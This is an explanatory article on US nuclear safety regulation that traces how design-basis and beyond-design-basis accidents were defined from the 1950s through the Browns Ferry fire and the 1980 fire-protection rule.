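# Design-Basis Accidents and Beyond-Design-Basis Events in Nuclear Safety Regulation

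## What a design-basis accident is

A design-basis accident is an accident that a nuclear plant must be able to withstand to be licensed. Although nobody expects the accident to happen, the designer assumes that it does, works out how the plant would behave, and has to show the regulator that the equipment would still protect the public. Each plant's list of these accidents is fixed before the plant starts to run. Engineers call accidents they judged too unlikely for the list "beyond design basis".

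The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, licenses American plants in this way, and regulators in other countries use versions of the same method. With a finite list, designers know what to build against and inspectors know what to check. However, a design can meet every requirement and still fail when the real event exceeds the one its designers assumed. Lochbaum (2013) made this point in *Accidents and Transients*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, with the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in mind.

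### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods into the core, but the core keeps producing heat. Splitting uranium creates smaller atoms called fission products. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) explains that these stay radioactive and keep giving off heat whatever the operators do. Most of reactor safety is about removing this decay heat.

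Immediately after shutdown, decay heat is roughly 7% of the reactor's previous operating power. It may fall to about 2% within the first hour and to 1% within the first day, according to the Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, which reproduces a US Department of Energy handbook. Other estimates are slightly lower. The European Nuclear Society's *Residual heat* gives about 5% for the first seconds, and Touran gives less than 1% within a day. The exact curve depends on how long the reactor had run and at what power.

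At these percentages, a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts still produces about 70 megawatts of heat at the moment it stops. A day later it produces about 10, enough to boil away some 15 tonnes of water an hour. *Calculation Of Decay Heat*, from the same handbook, describes how the core gets hotter until the fuel melts if nobody removes the heat. Used fuel also needs cooling after operators take it out of the reactor.

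Three barriers keep the fission products away from the public. The first is the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel pellets. The second is the coolant boundary, which consists of the reactor vessel and the pipes, pumps and valves that hold the cooling water under pressure. The third is the containment, which surrounds the other two and must be "essentially leak-tight" under Criterion 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the basic US design rules for reactors. Overheating threatens more than one barrier at a time because very hot cladding reacts with steam, which damages the tube and releases heat and hydrogen into the containment. A broken pipe opens the coolant boundary and puts the containment under pressure from hot steam.

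Cooling usually requires electric pumps. A running plant generates its own electricity, but when the reactor stops and the turbine trips, the plant draws off-site power from the grid. Criterion 17 requires two physically independent circuits for this, although both may pass through one switchyard. If the grid fails, emergency generators at the plant, usually diesels, start and power the pumps. Batteries supply instruments, controls and some valves, but they cannot run the large pumps and they drain within hours.

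The same criteria class the loss of all off-site power as an "anticipated operational occurrence", meaning that a plant should expect it at least once in its life. The generators are therefore there to handle an expected event. Losing the grid and the generators at the same time is a station blackout. Under the NRC's definition, the batteries may still be working when a station blackout begins.

Backing up one supply with another is an example of defense in depth, which the NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth* describes as several independent and redundant layers of protection, so that safety never rests on any single layer, however strong. The layers include physical barriers, duplicate safety equipment, access controls and emergency response. The idea comes from the trench warfare of the First World War. An NRC blog post (2016) traces its nuclear use to WASH-740, a 1957 Atomic Energy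 Commission study, which held that destruction of the core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". That reasoning depends on the lines being independent of one another. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that people have not always used or defined the term consistently.

### What the terms mean

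The legal starting point is the term "design bases", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (Part 50) defines. The design bases of a piece of equipment are the functions it must perform and the values its designers chose as "reference bounds for design". A pump's function might be to deliver water to the core, and its values would include a flow rate and a pressure. Designers may take such values from accepted engineering practice or derive them by analyzing a postulated accident.

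A design-basis accident is one that a plant "must be designed and built to withstand" without losing what it needs to protect public health and safety, according to the NRC's *Design-basis accident*. Lochbaum gives examples: the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel bursts, a control rod shoots out of the core, or the largest pump circulating water through the core seizes. These differ from anticipated occurrences, which do happen. The average American reactor had about one anticipated occurrence every two years, according to 2012 figures that Lochbaum cites.

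The regulator expects less of a plant after a design-basis accident than after an anticipated occurrence, according to the NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh. After an anticipated occurrence, the plant should be able to return to operation with no fuel damage. After a design-basis accident, the regulator accepts limited fuel damage as long as consequences outside the plant stay within fixed limits.

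According to the NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents*, a beyond-design-basis accident is one that could happen but that the designers had "not fully considered" because they thought its chances were too small. The word "fully" leaves room for some analysis, and the NRC adds that analysts do study such sequences to understand what a design can withstand. The judgment that an accident is too unlikely depends on the evidence available when it is made. The glossary gives no frequency below which an accident counts as too unlikely, though a rule that the NRC proposed in 2026 would set one.

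Such judgments can also shorten the list. Under Criterion 4, a designer may leave the violent mechanical effects of a pipe rupture, such as the whipping of the broken ends, out of the design basis if NRC-approved analyses show the rupture to be extremely improbable. The new estimate changes what the builder must provide, even though the pipe is as breakable as before.

The NRC's *Severe accident* defines a severe accident only vaguely, as one that challenges safety systems far more than expected. Nourbakhsh more usefully defines it as a very infrequent event in which multiple failures damage the core and release large amounts of radioactive material from it. In the worst cases, the core melts and the containment fails. "Severe" therefore describes what happens to the core, while "beyond design basis" describes what the designers assumed. The two often coincide, and people in the industry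 tend to use the terms interchangeably, but a beyond-design-basis event can leave the core undamaged. For example, Part 50 treats station blackout as something other than a design-basis accident, and a plant that gets its power back in time comes through the blackout with its core intact.

The meaning of "design-basis event" varies between documents. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants*, it covers normal operation, anticipated occurrences, design-basis accidents, external events and natural phenomena. In *Terms and Definitions*, a glossary from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, it means an external event or condition that the plant can withstand.

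### From a postulated accident to a purchased pump

The list of design-basis accidents determines which equipment counts as safety-related. Part 50 defines safety-related equipment as equipment the plant relies on during and after design-basis events to keep the coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off site to large radiation doses. Equipment that the plant does not rely on for any listed event falls outside the definition, even if it would be useful in some other emergency.

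Some pumps, for example, are there to inject water into the core after a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe break through which water escapes faster than the normal make-up system can replace it. The General Design Criteria require designers to assume breaks up to one equivalent to the "double-ended rupture" of the largest pipe in the cooling system, in which the pipe parts completely and water pours from both ends.

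Analysts calculate how quickly the water escapes, how far the pressure drops and how fast the fuel heats up. Criterion 35 requires the emergency cooling to remove heat fast enough to prevent fuel damage that would interfere with further cooling, and to keep the reaction between cladding and water negligible. The calculation determines how much water the pump must deliver, against what pressure, and how soon after the break.

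The same criterion requires the cooling system to work on either on-site or off-site power alone, even if any one component fails. The requirement to withstand one failure is called the single-failure criterion. One pump is therefore not enough unless other equipment can do its job. The timing also affects the electrical design, because Criterion 17 requires one of the off-site circuits to be available within a few seconds of a loss-of-coolant accident.

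The motor may have to run in conditions created by the accident. For electrical equipment exposed to such conditions, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the plant's owner to establish the temperature and pressure at the motor's location in the most severe design-basis accident for which the motor is needed. The owner must also account for humidity, chemical sprays and radiation, including radiation from contaminated water in nearby pipes, and add margins for uncertainty. Because testing a new motor shows little about how one that has been in a plant for decades would perform, testers must first age the specimen, naturally or artificially, to its condition at the end of its installed life. If that is impracticable, they may age it to a shorter life, and the owner must then replace or refurbish the motor at the end of that period unless further evidence shows that it will last longer.

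The owner can qualify a motor through tests of an identical or similar motor, experience under similar conditions, or analysis combined with partial test data. The specification closely follows the assumptions in the accident analysis. For example, the rule requires the owner to consider submergence only "if subject to being submerged", so if the pump room stays dry in the analysis, the owner can buy a motor for a dry room.

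The quality assurance appendix to Part 50 requires measures to ensure that engineers translate the design bases correctly into specifications and drawings, and that someone other than the original designer checks the design. Purchasing documents, including those of subcontractors, must contain or refer to the design bases. Before anyone installs or uses a pump, the plant must hold documentary evidence that it meets the purchase requirements. Criterion 37 also calls for a design that lets operators periodically test the whole emergency cooling sequence, including the switch from normal to emergency power, under conditions as close to the real ones as practical.

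The applicant compiles the results in a safety analysis report, which the NRC reviews before granting a license. The report has to show that the plant meets the relevant limits for each listed event. One limit Lochbaum mentions, for anticipated occurrences, is that pressure in the reactor vessel and its attached pipes should not exceed 110% of the design value. The requirements can conflict. Where a pipe passes through the containment wall, designers fit valves that close if the pipe breaks outside, to keep radioactive material from escaping. If such a valve closes when the pipe is intact, it may cut off water that the core needs. A good design has to meet both requirements, and the list of events determines which requirements the designer considers.

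These reports do not typically cover severe accidents, according to Nourbakhsh's history for the NRC. Regulators historically focused on making such accidents less likely, and assumed that defense in depth had made them so improbable that public safety did not require measures to limit their consequences. This approach depends heavily on the original judgment of likelihood. The pump's documentation is strong evidence that it will work after the postulated pipe break, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in an accident that nobody specified.

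### Accidents inside the plant and hazards outside it

The pump's pipe break starts inside the plant. Other entries on the list start outside, and designers arrive at them differently. The NRC groups natural hazards such as earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes and floods under a separate term, *Design-basis phenomena*. For these, the design basis is a magnitude, such as a height of water or a strength of ground motion. The newer rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection against external hazards* make this explicit by requiring protection up to "design-basis external hazard levels", and they add man-made hazards such as dams, transport routes and industrial sites.

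Designers can work out the largest possible pipe break from the plant's drawings, because a break can be no wider than the widest pipe in the system, but they have no such limit for a flood. Criterion 2 requires them to start from the most severe event "historically reported for the site and surrounding area" and to add enough margin for the limited accuracy, quantity and time span of the records, but it does not state how much is enough. The worst flood in a century of good records may be a very poor guide to the worst in a thousand years, and the margin has to cover the difference.

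In practice, "beyond design basis" has two meanings. For an accident that starts inside the plant, it usually means more failures than the designers assumed, such as a pipe break after which every emergency pump fails to start. For an external hazard, it means a hazard the designers considered, but at a greater severity than they assumed. EPRI's glossary uses the term in this second sense, for an external event whose intensity exceeds the level in the plant's license.

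A second pump protects against a mechanical fault in the first, but not against water that rises above the design height and enters a basement where both pumps stand, perhaps along with the switchgear and generators that feed them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It means that a modest error in the assumed water height can lead to the loss of several layers of protection at once.

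## From the maximum credible accident to a fixed list, 1950–1974

The list of design-basis accidents began as a single accident. In 1950 the Reactor Safeguards Committee, a panel advising the AEC, postulated one serious accident for each reactor: the fuel overheats or melts, the cooling system ruptures, and radioactive material escapes from an ordinary building. The committee recommended that nobody live within a radius, in miles, equal to one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. For a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, a common size today, the radius would be 17.3 miles, according to the NRC's training manual *Reactor Safety Course (R-800)*.

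Utilities could not buy that much empty land near the cities that would use the electricity. A gas-tight containment building offered a way to use smaller sites. In 1955 and 1956 the AEC received and approved applications for three large private reactors with containments, one each within about 35 miles of Chicago, New York and Detroit. Once the AEC accepted containment in place of distance, it had to decide what kind of accident the building should be able to contain.

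### One accident for each reactor

The AEC had no general design standards because, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), engineers still knew little about how reactor materials behaved and the agency wanted companies to try different designs. It therefore judged each application separately. In 1956, the chairman of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the successor to the 1950 panel, told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

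That same year, the ACRS concluded that there was too little information to be sure that a fast breeder reactor planned near Detroit would be safe at its site. The AEC's staff was more optimistic, and the commissioners granted the construction permit by three votes to one.

Applicants described the possible dangers in a hazards summary report, built around what became known as the maximum credible accident, whose consequences no other believable accident in the plant's lifetime would exceed. This was a compromise between two extremes. If the AEC had required protection against the worst conceivable accident, a meltdown with no containment, only sites hundreds of miles from any town would have qualified. WASH-740, the AEC's 1957 study, had estimated 3,400 early deaths in the worst case for a 500-megawatt reactor. If the AEC had instead accepted that safety equipment could deal with every accident,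 any site would have been acceptable, but only if the designers had overlooked nothing and the equipment never failed.

For a water-cooled reactor, the maximum credible accident was usually a complete break of a major pipe. The water flashes to steam, the fuel melts, and some of the fission products escape into the containment. Applicants agreed on this outline, but AEC staff complained of "wide variation" in the size of the accident, the methods of calculating doses and the doses that resulted (paper quoted at length in Parillo, 2019, *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria*). The staff attributed the variation partly to differences in plant design, but more to differences in engineering judgment. Two applicants could analyze similar plants and report very different hazards, and the AEC had no fixed dose to compare either result with.

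Developers also wanted to know which sites the AEC would reject before they spent money on them. The AEC proposed written site criteria in 1959. In a letter of October 1960, the ACRS advised against putting numbers in a regulation, for two reasons. Official numbers could stop applicants, who had done much to shape the existing approach, from contributing ideas. They could also make an applicant less alert to disadvantages of a site that came to light after approval. The second objection applies to any safety standard fixed in advance, because a company that has met the standard has less reason to keep looking for problems. The AEC went ahead anyway. Its press release, *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962), called the guides "an attempt to provide an objective basis" for siting as far as the technology allowed.

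### The 1962 calculation

The new regulation, 10 CFR Part 100, required applicants to calculate three distances. The first was the radius of an exclusion area under the plant owner's control. Someone standing on its boundary for the first two hours of the accident was to receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose; whole-body doses begin to cause deaths at about 300 rem.) The second was the radius of a low population zone, with the same limits for someone who stayed at its outer edge throughout the accident. The third, the distance to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people, had to be at least one and a third times the second.

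The method came from a companion report, *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (TID-14844; DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), which fixed the assumptions on which applicants had differed. The report assumed that all the radioactive gases such as xenon and krypton, half the iodine and 1% of the solids enter the containment. Half of that iodine sticks to surfaces inside the building, leaving a quarter of the core's iodine in the air. The report also assumed that the building leaks 0.1% of its contents a day.

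Iodine mattered most because the thyroid absorbs it. A reactor that has run for a long time holds about 25,100 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 per megawatt, so a 3,000-megawatt core holds about 75 million curies.

| Step | Iodine-131 (curies) |
|---|---|
| In the core: 25,100 × 3,000 | 75.3 million |
| Released into the containment: 50% | 37.7 million |
| Still airborne: half of that | 18.8 million |
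| Leaked in two hours: 0.1% a day for one-twelfth of a day | about 1,560 |

DiNunno and colleagues next estimated how much of the leak a person downwind would breathe in. They assumed a wind of one meter per second blowing steadily toward that person in stable air, which disperses the cloud slowly. For a 1,500-megawatt reactor, the largest in their table, they calculated an exclusion radius of 0.88 miles and a low population zone radius of 13.3 miles. In their formula, the dose is inversely proportional to distance raised to the power 1.5, so doubling the reactor's power increases each radius by about 60%. A 3,000-megawatt plant would have needed radii of about 1.4 and 21 miles.

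The dose limits had a weaker basis than the arithmetic. The 25 rem figure came from a recommendation for radiation workers, who could receive that dose once in an emergency without its counting toward their exposure record. An ACRS member had objected in 1959 that the figure was meant for planned exposures, such as a rescue, where someone could estimate the dose beforehand. No equivalent recommendation existed for the thyroid. The AEC paper that Parillo quotes attributes the 300 rem figure only to "staff discussions", and the radiation standards of the time would have implied about 150. Both numbers were reference values for comparing sites, and a footnote in Part 100 stated that neither was an acceptable emergency dose for the public.

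DiNunno and colleagues fitted the distances to siting decisions the AEC had already made. They said their method gave results "roughly reflecting current siting practices", and they checked it against 15 existing or proposed reactors. For the Dresden plant near Chicago, the calculated and actual exclusion distances were both half a mile. Indian Point, near New York, had an exclusion distance of 0.30 miles, while the method gave 0.48. Part 100 made the AEC's judgments consistent and visible, but its agreement with past practice was not evidence that past practice was safe. The AEC called the regulation an interim guide.

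### A core that melts and a building that holds

Most of the assumptions overstated the danger. DiNunno and colleagues estimated that assuming a constant leak rate, even though pressure would fall as steam condensed, could by itself make the doses 5 to 10 times too high. Shifts in the wind could lower the doses by a factor of 2 to 50, and better weather could lower them by a factor of 5 to 1,000. DiNunno and colleagues also left out the effect of water sprays and filters, which would remove iodine from the air.

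One assumption lowered the calculated release, and it outweighed most of the others. The containment was assumed to stay intact and leak at its design rate, even though the core inside had melted. In the example above, only 1,560 of the 18.8 million curies of airborne iodine-131 escape during the first two hours. If the containment failed at the outset, up to 12,000 times as much could escape. DiNunno and colleagues wrote that without the containment, the consequences would grow by "many orders of magnitude".

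The AEC had considered this possibility. Notes on a draft of the criteria from August 1960, which Parillo reproduces, describe the "real basis" for the distance to a city as a sudden release with no containment. The city was to be far enough away that the dose at its edge would kill about half the people fully exposed to it. The version published for comment in 1961 included the aim that even in an accident "not normally considered credible", the number killed "should not be catastrophic". Several commenters objected to the wording, and the AEC left it out of the final rule. In that rule, the AEC kept the distance to towns and acknowledged that worse accidents were conceivable, but it did not require applicants to analyze one.

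The calculation included the fission products from a melted core but left out what the molten fuel might do to the containment building. Officials were comfortable with this because they regarded the containment as independent of the core. Until 1966 they did not expect a meltdown by itself to breach the containment. They knew that a violent rupture of the reactor vessel might both melt the core and break the building, but they did not consider such a rupture credible.

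The companies, meanwhile, used Part 100 to build closer to towns. They asked the AEC to reduce the required distances if they installed sprays, air filters and other safety equipment, and it agreed for five plants between 1963 and 1965. At San Onofre in California, it also accepted that emergency cooling would limit melting to 6% of the core. In November 1964 the ACRS accepted most safety equipment as a substitute for distance, but excluded emergency core cooling, which "might not function for several reasons". For siting, applicants had to assume that the cooling had failed and the core had melted.

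Even generous credit for safeguards had limits. In 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to build two reactors with double containments at Ravenswood, in the middle of New York City. AEC staff calculated that, with every safeguard working, the leakage would have to stay near one ten-thousandth of a cubic foot per minute. The company withdrew the application in late 1963, citing cheaper power from Labrador.

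### Larger reactors and the Ergen task force

Larger reactors produce more decay heat. Just after shutdown, the 48-megawatt reactor at Piqua, Ohio, would produce about 3 megawatts of it, and a 3,200-megawatt reactor would produce more than 220. By the mid-1960s, utilities were ordering reactors of the larger size.

In 1965 Brookhaven National Laboratory reexamined the WASH-740 accident for a 3,200-megawatt reactor with no working safety equipment. Its analysts estimated that within hours the core would melt through the bottom of the reactor vessel. It might then melt through the concrete floor of the containment and into the ground, solidifying before it sank 100 feet. People called this the China syndrome. Soil would filter much of the radioactive material, so this route would probably not cause lethal doses beyond the exclusion area. The finding mattered for regulation because it meant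 a melted core could breach the containment by itself, so the containment was not an independent barrier. Brookhaven never completed or published the study, and an internal AEC summary from 1969 listed public relations among the important reasons. Opponents of nuclear power later used the missing report as evidence of a cover-up.

The ACRS took up the problem in the summer of 1966, while reviewing two large plants, Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2. It asked both manufacturers whether they could protect the containment from a molten core. General Electric said it could not for its design, and argued that emergency cooling would prevent melting. Westinghouse thought that a "core catcher" under the vessel might work. The ACRS concluded that nobody yet knew enough to design such a device with confidence. It recommended better pipes and vessels to make a loss of coolant less likely, and better emergency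 cooling to keep the core from melting if coolant was lost.

Some members wanted to go further and recommend safety features for accidents in which emergency cooling failed. To head off a formal letter recommending them, the commissioners set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its eleven members, six from industry and five from AEC-supported laboratories, were to consider how far better cooling could prevent a meltdown, how a large mass of molten fuel would behave and interact with the containment, and what equipment could deal with it.

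The last three questions required long, expensive research, so the group concentrated on the first. In its report, published in late 1967, the group found that stronger emergency cooling was feasible and worthwhile. It also acknowledged that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. Nourbakhsh's history for the NRC quotes a description of this finding as a "milestone in the evolution of reactor regulation".

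The AEC put its effort into quality control and emergency cooling, the half of the finding that it could turn into requirements, and did little about what would happen after a core had melted. The ACRS wrote in February 1968 that the agency should also study ways of coping with a meltdown. In 1964 the committee had refused to rely on emergency cooling when judging a site, but by 1968 the containment itself depended on that cooling.

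### Written criteria and the single-failure rule

While this argument went on, the AEC was replacing case-by-case review of plant designs. Under that practice, the list of hazards had grown with each unusual site. Reviewers first considered tornadoes for a plant in Arkansas, hurricanes for one in Florida and earthquakes for plants in California, and then began to ask about them elsewhere. Experience also added requirements. After a tornado disabled all five off-site power lines to Dresden 1, which had no emergency AC generator, the AEC began to expect one small diesel generator, later a larger one, and later still a redundant set. In 1966 it required on-site power for emergency core cooling, which meant the diesels had to be larger still.

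AEC staff began drafting the General Design Criteria in the spring of 1965 and published a first version that November. Revised drafts followed in July 1967 and February 1971, and the last became Appendix A to Part 50. Comparing the versions shows how the Ergen debate shaped the design basis:

| Version | Containment | Emergency core cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Must withstand a full meltdown | Single failures covered in slightly different words |
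| 1967 | Meltdown requirement gone; margin for chemical reactions if emergency cooling fails | At least two systems, preferably of different design |
| 1971 | Must allow for reactions from degraded, "but not total failure" of, emergency cooling | One system, which must withstand a single failure |

Under the first draft, the containment had to survive a melted core. Six years later, the criteria did not mention core melt, and the designer could assume that emergency cooling would at least partly work. The cooling requirement also became less strict about guarding against shared design faults, which are unlikely in two systems built on different principles but may well occur in one system with duplicate pumps.

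This scheme relied heavily on the single-failure criterion. The 1967 draft defined a single failure as an occurrence that stops a component from performing its safety function, and counted several failures with one cause as one failure. It also separated active components from passive ones, such as pipes, which work without moving. A system met the criterion if it still worked after any one active component failed while all passive components worked, and after any one passive component failed while all active components worked. The draft did not settle when to assume a passive failure in a fluid system.

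Read literally, the definition covers common-cause failures. But the introduction to the 1971 criteria listed common-mode failures, in which similar components fail in the same way, among the subjects for which the AEC had not yet developed criteria. According to the NRC's manual, revised three decades later, this was still the case. It was much easier for a designer to prove that a system would survive the loss of one pump or valve than to prove that nothing could disable both pumps at once.

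The criteria gave few numbers. They required "abundant" cooling, but the designer proposed how much was enough and the regulator had to agree. The AEC filled in details through regulatory guides, which it began to issue in 1970. The guides were not binding, but a utility usually found it easier to follow a method the staff had already accepted than to defend another. By 1978 there were more than 100 guides.

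### The core-cooling hearings

Emergency core cooling was the part of the design basis that depended most on quantitative analysis. The Ergen group had concluded that engineers could already predict the main events of a large pipe break with reasonable assurance, but experiments in 1970 and 1971 cast doubt on this. Engineers in Idaho tested a small model of a reactor's cooling system for the AEC, and much of the emergency water escaped through the break with the steam before reaching the model core. The model was too small and simple to prove that a real system would fail, but the result undermined confidence in the computer programs that applicants used to show that their systems would work.

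The AEC issued interim criteria in June 1971. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, challenged them in successive plant licensing cases, and the AEC moved the dispute into a single national hearing that ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Some of the most damaging testimony came from engineers at the AEC's own laboratories, who doubted that the computer programs could predict what would happen in a full-size core.

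The AEC settled the matter at the end of 1973 with a new rule, Section 50.46 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A plant's calculations must show that after a loss-of-coolant accident:

- the cladding never gets hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C), where the interim criteria had allowed 2,300°F;
- oxidation nowhere consumes more than 17% of the cladding's original thickness;
- the reaction between cladding and water produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the metal around the fuel reacted;
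- the core keeps a shape that water can still cool; and
- cooling continues for as long as the decay heat requires.

The first two limits work together because cladding becomes brittle as it reacts with steam, and the reaction speeds up as the metal gets hotter. Brittle cladding can shatter when cold water reaches it, and broken fuel is harder to cool, so the limits are meant to keep the cladding strong enough to survive the water's return.

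With this rule, the AEC answered doubts about the calculations partly by prescribing how to do them. Appendix K to Part 50 listed features that every calculation had to include, many of them deliberately pessimistic. No one had to know exactly what would happen in the core, as long as the real outcome would be milder than the calculated one.

### How the mature method works

By the mid-1970s the single maximum credible accident had become a set of events. In 1975 the AEC's successor, the NRC, first published its *Standard Review Plan*, the handbook its reviewers follow. Chapter 15 groups the events by their effect on the reactor.

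| Type of event | Example |
|---|---|
| Too much heat removed by the steam system | A steam pipe breaks |
| Too little heat removed by the steam system | The turbine trips |
| Coolant flow falls | A circulating pump seizes |
| The chain reaction speeds up or becomes uneven | A control rod shoots out of the core |
| Too much coolant | Emergency injection starts by mistake |
| Too little coolant | A cooling pipe breaks |
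| Radioactive material escapes from another system | Workers drop a used fuel assembly |

A second classification, by expected frequency, determines which damage limits apply. Its classes were broad and rested largely on judgment. Within each type, the applicant looks for the limiting case, the one that comes closest to a limit. If the plant passes that case, reviewers treat milder cases of the same type as covered.

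The large pipe break shows the method in full. For a pressurized-water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling, an analysis under Appendix K goes roughly like this:

1. The analyst sets unfavorable starting conditions. The reactor has been running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for errors in measurement, and the hottest fuel is as hot as the license permits.
2. A main cooling pipe parts completely and instantly, and off-site power is lost at the worst time. The analyst also assumes the most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling equipment. This is often the loss of one diesel generator, which can take half the emergency pumps with it.
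3. Within about half a minute most of the water flashes to steam and leaves through the break. The chain reaction stops, because it needs the water to slow its neutrons, but the fuel is still full of heat and the cladding temperature jumps.
4. Tanks of water under gas pressure empty into the system once its pressure falls below theirs. The analyst must treat the water that arrives while steam is still rushing out as lost through the break, a rule that reflects the Idaho tests.
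5. Water from the tanks and the surviving pumps refills the bottom of the vessel. The core is still uncovered and heating up. The analyst takes decay heat as 20% higher than the 1971 industry standard.
6. The water rises through the core and cools the fuel from the bottom up. The cladding often reaches its highest temperature during this stage, which the analyst compares with 2,200°F.
7. The pumps later draw water from the containment floor and recirculate it for as long as the core needs cooling.

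The analyst repeats the calculation for breaks of different sizes and in different places, and the worst result counts.

Whether an assumption is conservative depends on what the analyst is testing. Tests of containment strength use assumptions that raise the pressure inside the containment, while tests of core cooling use assumptions that lower it, because low pressure around the break slows the water's return to the core. The two calculations therefore describe the same accident in incompatible ways.

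The dose calculation differed still more because it kept the TID-14844 release, which assumed a melted core, even though the same pipe break was also analyzed as leaving the core intact. Regulators also used that release to set allowable leak rates, spray performance and the radiation that equipment must survive. The design basis thus still included the radioactive material from a meltdown, but did not require the plant to withstand the meltdown itself.

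### The case for the method and its premise

Regulators chose this approach partly because they had little alternative. In 1962 DiNunno and colleagues wrote that the technology did not yet allow anyone to quantify all the factors that mattered, and they quoted experts who considered any numerical estimate of a major accident's likelihood meaningless. Few reactors had run long enough to show how often a pump or valve would fail. The design-basis method did not require these failure rates, because analysts assumed that the failures would occur. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of the Reactor Safety Study*, calls the philosophy of the period "conservative" and "qualitative".

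The method also does not depend on knowing why the pipe broke, since corrosion, a bad weld and an unforeseen cause all lead to the same calculation. A reviewer can easily check whether the applicant used the prescribed assumptions and whether the calculated temperature is below 2,200°F. This was an improvement on the 1950s, when each applicant chose which accident to analyze and what dose was tolerable.

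This approach assumes that a plant able to survive the worst listed accidents can also survive everything else worth worrying about. The list therefore has to include the worst credible accidents, and someone has to decide which accidents are credible. A rupture of the reactor vessel would be worse than any pipe break, and containments are not designed for it. In November 1965 the ACRS recommended that industry develop ways to limit the consequences of such a rupture, but industry and AEC representatives strongly disagreed. A few plants near large populations had to strengthen the cavity around the vessel, but for most plants the response was better manufacture and inspection. In 1974 the ACRS put the chance of vessel failure at less than one in a million per vessel per year. That is a good reason to leave vessel rupture off the list, but regulators had left it off long before the estimate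 was made. By 1974 the British safety specialist F. R. Farmer had also attacked the idea of a sharp line between credible and incredible accidents.

The premise also requires that accidents can be ranked, so that equipment able to handle the larger one can also handle the smaller. This is reasonable for the volume of water a pump must deliver, but other demands do not follow the same order. A large break empties the system and lowers the pressure within seconds, so tanks and low-pressure pumps can refill it. A small break may leave the pressure too high for them, and the plant then depends on different pumps for much longer, with operators making decisions during that time. The Ergen task force had pointed out in 1967 that small breaks might matter for safety, but attention remained mainly on the large break.

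## Accidents outside the list and the rules added for them, 1975–2009

Over the next three decades, most of the serious trouble at American plants came from events the accident analyses had left out or treated lightly, such as multiple failures from a single cause, small leaks, operators' mistakes and the loss of all AC power. Each time, the NRC wrote rules for that problem, but it rarely added the accident to the design-basis list. Leaving it off the list affected how good the new equipment had to be, how closely inspectors looked at it, and in some cases whether utilities had to do anything.

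### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were resealing a hole in the wall between the cable spreading room, directly below the control room, and the Unit 1 reactor building. They had opened the seal to add cables to those already running through it. One of them held a lit candle beside the new foam to check for air leaks, which was common practice. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher in the cable room, so the draft pulled the flame into the foam and ignited it. The workers tried to put the fire out where it had started. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), they apparently did not realize that it was spreading on the other side of the wall.

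The fire burned for about seven and a half hours. According to the NRC's *No Undue Risk*, it destroyed more than 1,600 cables, 628 of which powered or controlled safety equipment. Operators received both real and false signals that equipment was starting and stopping on its own. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling. Unit 2 lost part of its own, or most of it according to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016).

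Operators saved Unit 1 by improvising. They opened relief valves to lower the pressure, then added water with a condensate booster pump, which normally returns water from the turbine, and with the small pumps that serve the control rod drives. The accident analysis did not rely on any of these pumps. What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire* estimates that the water was only about an hour from dropping below the top of the core.

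Browns Ferry had duplicate safety systems, as the single-failure criterion requires, but their cables ran close enough together for one fire to reach both. A plant could meet the criterion without anyone checking its cable routes.

There had been warnings before the Browns Ferry fire. In 1968, overheated cables at San Onofre burned more than 500 others, including many that served safety equipment and its backups, and a similar fire followed at Indian Point in 1971. The AEC responded with rules on separating cables, but only for new construction. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, the NRC's review of the lessons, Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) pointed out that Browns Ferry's construction permit dated from 1966 and that many things evident by the time of the review had not been evident earlier. This is a fair defense of the 1966 decision but a weaker one of the 1970–72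 operating license review, which came after the San Onofre fire.

The AEC had also encouraged plants to fight electrical fires with carbon dioxide because it worried that water would short-circuit backup systems. The fire insurers' experts had wanted sprinklers or hoses as well. The staff at Browns Ferry held off using water for hours, and when they did use it, a single hose put the fire out within half an hour.

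### A fire rule without a design-basis fire

The NRC could have treated fire like a pipe break by specifying the worst credible fire and requiring plants to withstand it. It decided against this. When it issued the final fire rule in November 1980, the NRC (1980) explained that nobody could predict the conditions under which a fire would start and spread, so it had specified the protective features "rather than the design basis fire". Outside the containment, a plant could protect the duplicate equipment it needed for shutdown in any of three ways:

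- a barrier between the two sets that could resist fire for three hours;
- a one-hour barrier, with automatic detection and suppression; or
- at least 20 feet of clear space between the sets, again with automatic detection and suppression.

If none of these was possible, the plant needed another way to shut down that did not depend on anything in the area where the fire might occur.

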